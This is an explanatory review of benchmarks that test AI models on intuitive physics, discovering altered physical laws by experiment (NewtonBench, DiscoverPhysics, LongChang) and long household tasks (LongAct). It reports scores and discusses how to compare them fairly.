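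Many video models can't answer questions, so researchers borrow a method from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at surprising events. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes how testers calculate a surprise score for each frame from the model's output, for example from the difference between the predicted frame and the actual one. A model that has learned the physics should have higher surprise scores for a physically impossible video than for a possible one. Guessing which video is impossible would be right half the time.

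In 2025 most models performed at chance on *IntPhys 2*, while people were almost perfect. Moving shadows, natural obstructions and moving cameras make the test harder than earlier ones of this kind, and also make the objects harder to see. A model may therefore fail because it lost track of an object.

Physics-IQ tests prediction more directly. A video generator gets the start of a real clip and has to produce the rest.

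*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) uses self-contained physics problems instead of long interactive tasks. Experts wrote problems like those a mentor might give a junior researcher, with checkpoints that show how far a model got. In September 2025, CritPt's developers described "a striking gap" between what models could do and what physics research requires. This finding predates GPT-5.5 and its successors, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

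### NewtonBench

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, built 324 tasks in which an agent has to find a physical law by experiment. They started with one textbook law from each of 12 areas: gravitation, electric charges, electric currents, heat conduction, refraction, polarised light, radioactive decay, damped oscillation, the speed of sound, springs, heat transfer and the Bose–Einstein distribution, which describes how particles share energy. They then altered the laws in steps so that a model couldn't simply recite them. One series for gravity goes as follows:

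| Version | Force between two masses |
|---|---|
| Real law | G m₁m₂ / r² |
| Easy | G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5 |
| Medium | G′ (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5 |
| Hard | G′ (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5 |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G and G′ are constants. Each textbook law has three such series, which gives 108 altered laws in total.

Each altered law appears in three settings. In the first, the agent measures the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is part of a simple or complex system with other equations, which the instructions explain. In the simple system for sound, for example, the agent sets the properties of a gas and the distance d to a wall, and learns only the time t that an echo takes to return. It has to calculate the speed of sound as 2d/t before it can look for the law that determines that speed.

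The agent chooses its own experiments, in up to ten rounds of up to 20 measurements each. In the gravity example, doubling the distance r divides the force by about 2.8, or 2^1.5, which shows that the exponent is 1.5. The medium and hard laws depend on distance in the same way, so the agent has to change the masses to tell them apart. If it starts with equal masses and doubles one of them, the force becomes 4 times as large under the medium law and 2.25 times as large under the hard one.

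The main score, *symbolic accuracy*, is the share of tasks in which the submitted equation is equivalent to the hidden law. It ignores the values of physical constants such as G′, which are hard to measure exactly. A language model decides whether the equations are equivalent, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. A second score measures how well the equation predicts new values:

error = √( average of [ln(ŷ + 1) − ln(y + 1)]² )

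Here y is the true value and ŷ is the prediction. The logarithms prevent very large values from dominating the result.

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025, four times each. The table gives symbolic accuracy for five of them. The figure for each of the three settings is the average of the published scores for easy, medium and hard laws.

| Model | Law alone | Simple system | Complex system | All tasks | All tasks, with code tool |
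|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80% | 59% | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 70% | 42% | 65.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 55% | 28% | 53.1% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 56% | 24% | 50.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 5.8% | 18.9% |

Scores fell as the systems became more complex, although the laws to be found were the same. GPT-5 found 87.5% of the hard laws when each was presented alone, but 40.3% when they were part of complex systems. The systems are small, with the simple ones adding an average of 1.75 known equations and the complex ones 2.4. The drop also varied by subject. Average accuracy across the models fell from 68% to 3% for heat transfer, but from 60% to 45% for the speed of sound.

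The code tool let agents run Python programs, for example to fit a curve to their measurements. It helped weak models, which otherwise made arithmetic mistakes, but seemed to harm stronger ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models used the tool to refine the first equation that fitted reasonably well instead of looking for a better one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed to run code even once, phrases such as "what if" became much rarer in its reasoning, relative to phrases such as "verify". Zheng and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. The harm is also uncertain for the two best models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their scores fell by only 2.6 and 1.7 points, little more than the variation between repeated runs.

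### Checks on NewtonBench and newer results

The prediction error has weaknesses that affect some results. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, recalculated it for 576 runs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The benchmark's program skips inputs where an equation gives no answer. One equation for refraction gave answers at only 770 of 4,259 valid inputs and still received an ordinary-looking error. Only 29 of the 576 equations failed to give complete predictions, so skipping inputs matters mostly for comparisons between similar scores. The program also ignores whether a prediction is positive or negative.

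Mandve and Fernando also had a program choose the measurements after a standard first set. Choosing them at random worked about as well as choosing those on which the candidate equations disagreed most. GPT-4.1 with a code tool found 11 of 24 laws with random choice and 10 with each of two disagreement rules. They tested only laws on their own, without noise, so choosing experiments carefully may matter more on harder tasks.

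*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) tested three smaller models on NewtonBench. With a plain loop of reasoning and experiments, Muse-Glimmer-30B found 66.5% of the laws, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 46.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 37.7%. A harness that recorded each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it raised these figures to 72.1%, 60.9% and 53.0%. None of the three reached GPT-5's 2025 result, but they are too small to indicate what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do.

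### Discovery with less help

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses NewtonBench in its tests, notes that NewtonBench agents already know which variables matter. Two newer benchmarks remove some of this help.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds, which they investigate by releasing particles and recording their paths with some noise. A world might contain invisible matter, or a force that regularly switches between attraction and repulsion. To pass, an agent has to predict new paths accurately and explain the physics well enough to satisfy an expert's rubric, which a model judge applies.

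Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and 50.0% with five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%. GPT-5.5 predicted paths more accurately, but Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly higher average explanation score (0.61 versus 0.59). According to Wiemann and colleagues, GPT-5.5 tended to choose a type of law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

LongChang also leaves the agent to notice that there is something to discover. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and told them to explore. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics was different. In one room, a constant force drove a red ball north, and any push or throw paused the force for a while. The agents could build instruments, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

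A discovery counted only if the agent's report stated the law correctly and its experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra achieved this in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the evidence, and the two models that passed most often were also from OpenAI. People should therefore review a sample of the reports before anyone relies on the differences between models on this check.

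GPT-6 Astra's reports were usually well supported but incomplete. In one room, it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but it didn't establish how the force depended on distance. It typically stopped after about 40 of its 100 turns, and raising the limit to 500 made no difference. When Yang and colleagues told it to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. When they prevented it from building instruments, the rate fell to 4.8%.

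### Scoring forecasts instead of equations

Two different equations can make the same predictions, and a wrong equation can still be useful. Murphy therefore scores the Model Discovery Agent on what it predicts will happen under new *interventions*, meaning changes that somebody makes to a system. The basic score is

normalised error = average of (forecast − outcome)² / s²

where s is a typical size for the quantity, so that errors in different units are comparable.

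In one test, the agent studies a simulated patient with diabetes. It starts with two recorded episodes and chooses four more from 48 combinations of meals and insulin doses. It then forecasts the patient's blood sugar under twelve combinations it hasn't tried, given the first 45 minutes of each. The other two tests involve the speed of chemical reactions and the electrical activity of a nerve cell. In all three, the agent forecast better than a language model that predicted directly from the data.

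One equation in the chemistry results would probably pass under one way of scoring and fail under the other. The true rate depended on only two of seven inputs, the amounts of enzyme and of one other substance. The equation that *LLM-AutoSciLab* found also included weak effects of temperature, acidity and three other substances. Its forecasts had an error of 0.018, well under the pass mark of 0.05, but a judge comparing equations would probably mark it wrong. Comparing equations is the better test for someone who wants to know the mechanism, but someone who wants to choose a dose is better served by a test of forecasts. The forecasts must include interventions unlike those in the training data, or an agent could pass by interpolating.

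In these tests GPT-5.6 Luna only proposed the equations, so the results don't measure what a frontier model can do alone.

### Household tasks

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongAct, a benchmark of 300 tasks in simulated homes with several rooms. A typical task has nine goals, such as putting a laptop on a certain desk and switching on a lamp. The agent has eight commands for moving and looking around and seven for handling objects, such as "pick" and "open". It doesn't have to control a robot's joints, and it is given the distance and outline of each object it can see, so the benchmark mostly tests planning, memory and finding the right object.

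Zhu and colleagues say that people typically need more than 500 steps for a task, although their human tester averaged about 430. Agents often need over 2,000. The table shows the share of objects that ended up in the right place and condition, and the share of tasks in which every object did. HoloMind is a harness that divides up the task, keeps a map of the objects the agent has seen, and checks each action.

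| Who did the task | Objects right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 with HoloMind | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% |

The harness made far more difference than the choice between these two models. HoloMind's checking component was especially important. Without it, Qwen3-VL-32B got only 29.2% of objects right and used almost eight times as many handling steps. A language model attributed 46% of the failures to carrying out actions, 28% to planning and 26% to perception or memory.

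Zhu and colleagues consider BEHAVIOR-1K the closest earlier benchmark to LongAct. It is based on 1,000 household activities and specifies goals by category, while LongAct gives agents requests in ordinary language. LongAct's results and models are no longer recent as of late 2026. The much newer Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41.4% of tasks in EmbodiedLab, a simulated laboratory where the agent has to control a robot arm itself.

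### Results for the same models

The next table compares these results with results on long tasks without physical content. It includes only tests in which the model acts. A blank cell means the table has no comparable score, though someone may have tested the model.

| Test and measure | Date and harness | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
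| NewtonBench, laws found | 2025, experiment tool, no code | 75.9% | | | | |
| DiscoverPhysics, worlds passed in one attempt | May 2026, experiment and curve-fitting tools | | 26.4% | 21.7% | | |
| LongChang, laws found with evidence | October 2026, simulated room | | | | 0% | 16.7% |
| LongAct, tasks completed | 2026, HoloMind | 16.0% | | | | |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | June 2026, up to 500 steps | | 13.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% or 44.3%* | |
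| Vending-Bench 2, final balance | By September 2026, Andon Labs' harness | | $10,937 | | $11,182 | $15,515 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | METR's harness | about 3 hours | | | | |

*Two leaderboard entries from December 2026, which may use a different release of the benchmark.

Scores are roughly comparable within a row, apart from the marked cell, but not across rows, because the harness, the date and the definition of success all differ. No model has a score in more than three rows, and the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have none.

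A model's percentage scores on two benchmarks don't show which ability is stronger, because each score depends on which tasks the designers included. GPT-5 scored 75.9% on discovering laws in NewtonBench and 16.0% on housework in LongAct. Its NewtonBench score would have been 92% if the benchmark contained only easy laws in simple systems, and 40% if it contained only hard laws in complex systems. LongAct would also be easier with three goals per task instead of nine.

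### Three sounder comparisons

*The gap to skilled people.* If people and models try the same tasks, a difficult set of tasks lowers both scores. A simple measure is

share of human performance = (model's score − chance) / (people's score − chance)

A video model that scores 50% on IntPhys 2 gets zero after adjusting for chance, because guessing also gives 50%. GPT-5's share on LongAct is 64% if the score counts objects and 24% if it counts completed tasks, so a fair comparison needs the same kind of scoring on both benchmarks. The human tester and the model also need to work under the same conditions. On LongAct, the tester steered the robot with a keyboard and mouse, while GPT-5 had a harness that planned and kept records. For law discovery, the natural comparison would be with physicists given the same ten rounds of experiments and the same tools.

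If long software tasks and physics tasks depend on the same abilities, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, however hard each set is. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Opus 5 on both LongChang and Vending-Bench 2, but two models would rank in the same order on two unrelated tests half the time by chance. A useful comparison needs many more models, all run with the same harness.

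Rankings can differ even between benchmarks that seem to test the same thing. Yu and colleagues ran three models with the same plain loop on three benchmarks that all involve finding a hidden law by experiment:

| Model | NewtonBench, laws found | Chemical reactions, laws found | DiscoverPhysics, explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 69.1% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 64.2% | 0.30 |
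| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 87.7% | 0.54 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came last on NewtonBench and first on the other two. Comparing a long software benchmark with NewtonBench alone might lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with the chemistry tasks. A comparison between physics tasks and long tasks should therefore use several benchmarks of each kind.

Wiemann and colleagues also ran a version of DiscoverPhysics in which the computer released the particles from random positions. The physics was the same, and the agent still saw the resulting paths and proposed laws, so any difference in scores came from its choice of experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored higher when they chose the experiments themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained more. The open models scored about the same in both versions, which suggests that they chose experiments no better than chance.

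This is the best of the three comparisons for isolating the effect of interaction, because it doesn't require matching the difficulty of unrelated tasks. The two versions are equally long, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A designer could also measure the effect of length by running the same worlds with one hidden law and with several that depend on one another.

### Do models lack physical understanding?

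If a careful comparison still found that a model did worse on physics tasks than on long software tasks, the model might not understand how physical things behave. Or it might understand them well enough but have trouble seeing the scene, using the tools or persisting with the task.

Video tests provide the best evidence that models lack an understanding of physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) compared three types of model. V-JEPA, which learns by predicting an abstract summary of missing parts of a video, learned to detect many impossible events. Models that predict pixels, and language models that learned to process video only after training on text, performed poorly on the task. This pattern would make sense if text teaches a model less about moving objects than video does. According to the paper, however, failure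 on these tests doesn't show that such models can't understand physics.

A tester could separate perception from understanding by also describing the same events in words. If a model shows no surprise at a video of a ball vanishing behind a screen, the problem is in perception if it labels a written description of the event impossible, and in understanding if it accepts the description too. The description would have to avoid familiar examples, because the model's training data may include accounts of infant research that mention vanishing balls.

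In tests where the agent acts, most of the evidence favours the second explanation. GPT-5 found hard laws much less often when they were part of a complex system than when they were isolated, even though it had the equations for the rest of the system. In LongAct, Qwen3-VL-32B got 6% of objects right on its own and 51% with a better harness, without any retraining. Agents in EmbodiedLab also did far better when the environment handled the equipment for them.

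Many failures in law discovery also look like general faults in reasoning from evidence. Yu and colleagues examined 243 NewtonBench runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 25% of them, the agent made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. Agents made similar mistakes on biological data and in AI research, which don't involve moving objects.

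Low scores on NewtonBench, DiscoverPhysics and LongChang are weak evidence of ignorance about real physics, because the laws in these tests are deliberately false. Knowing the real law of gravity may mislead an agent that has to discover a different one. *PhysGym* (2025) can measure this effect with 97 physics problems in which the tester controls how much the description reveals about the physical situation. An agent that does better when the description names the quantities as masses and distances is benefiting from its knowledge of physics, while one that does worse is probably relying on what it remembers instead of what it measures.
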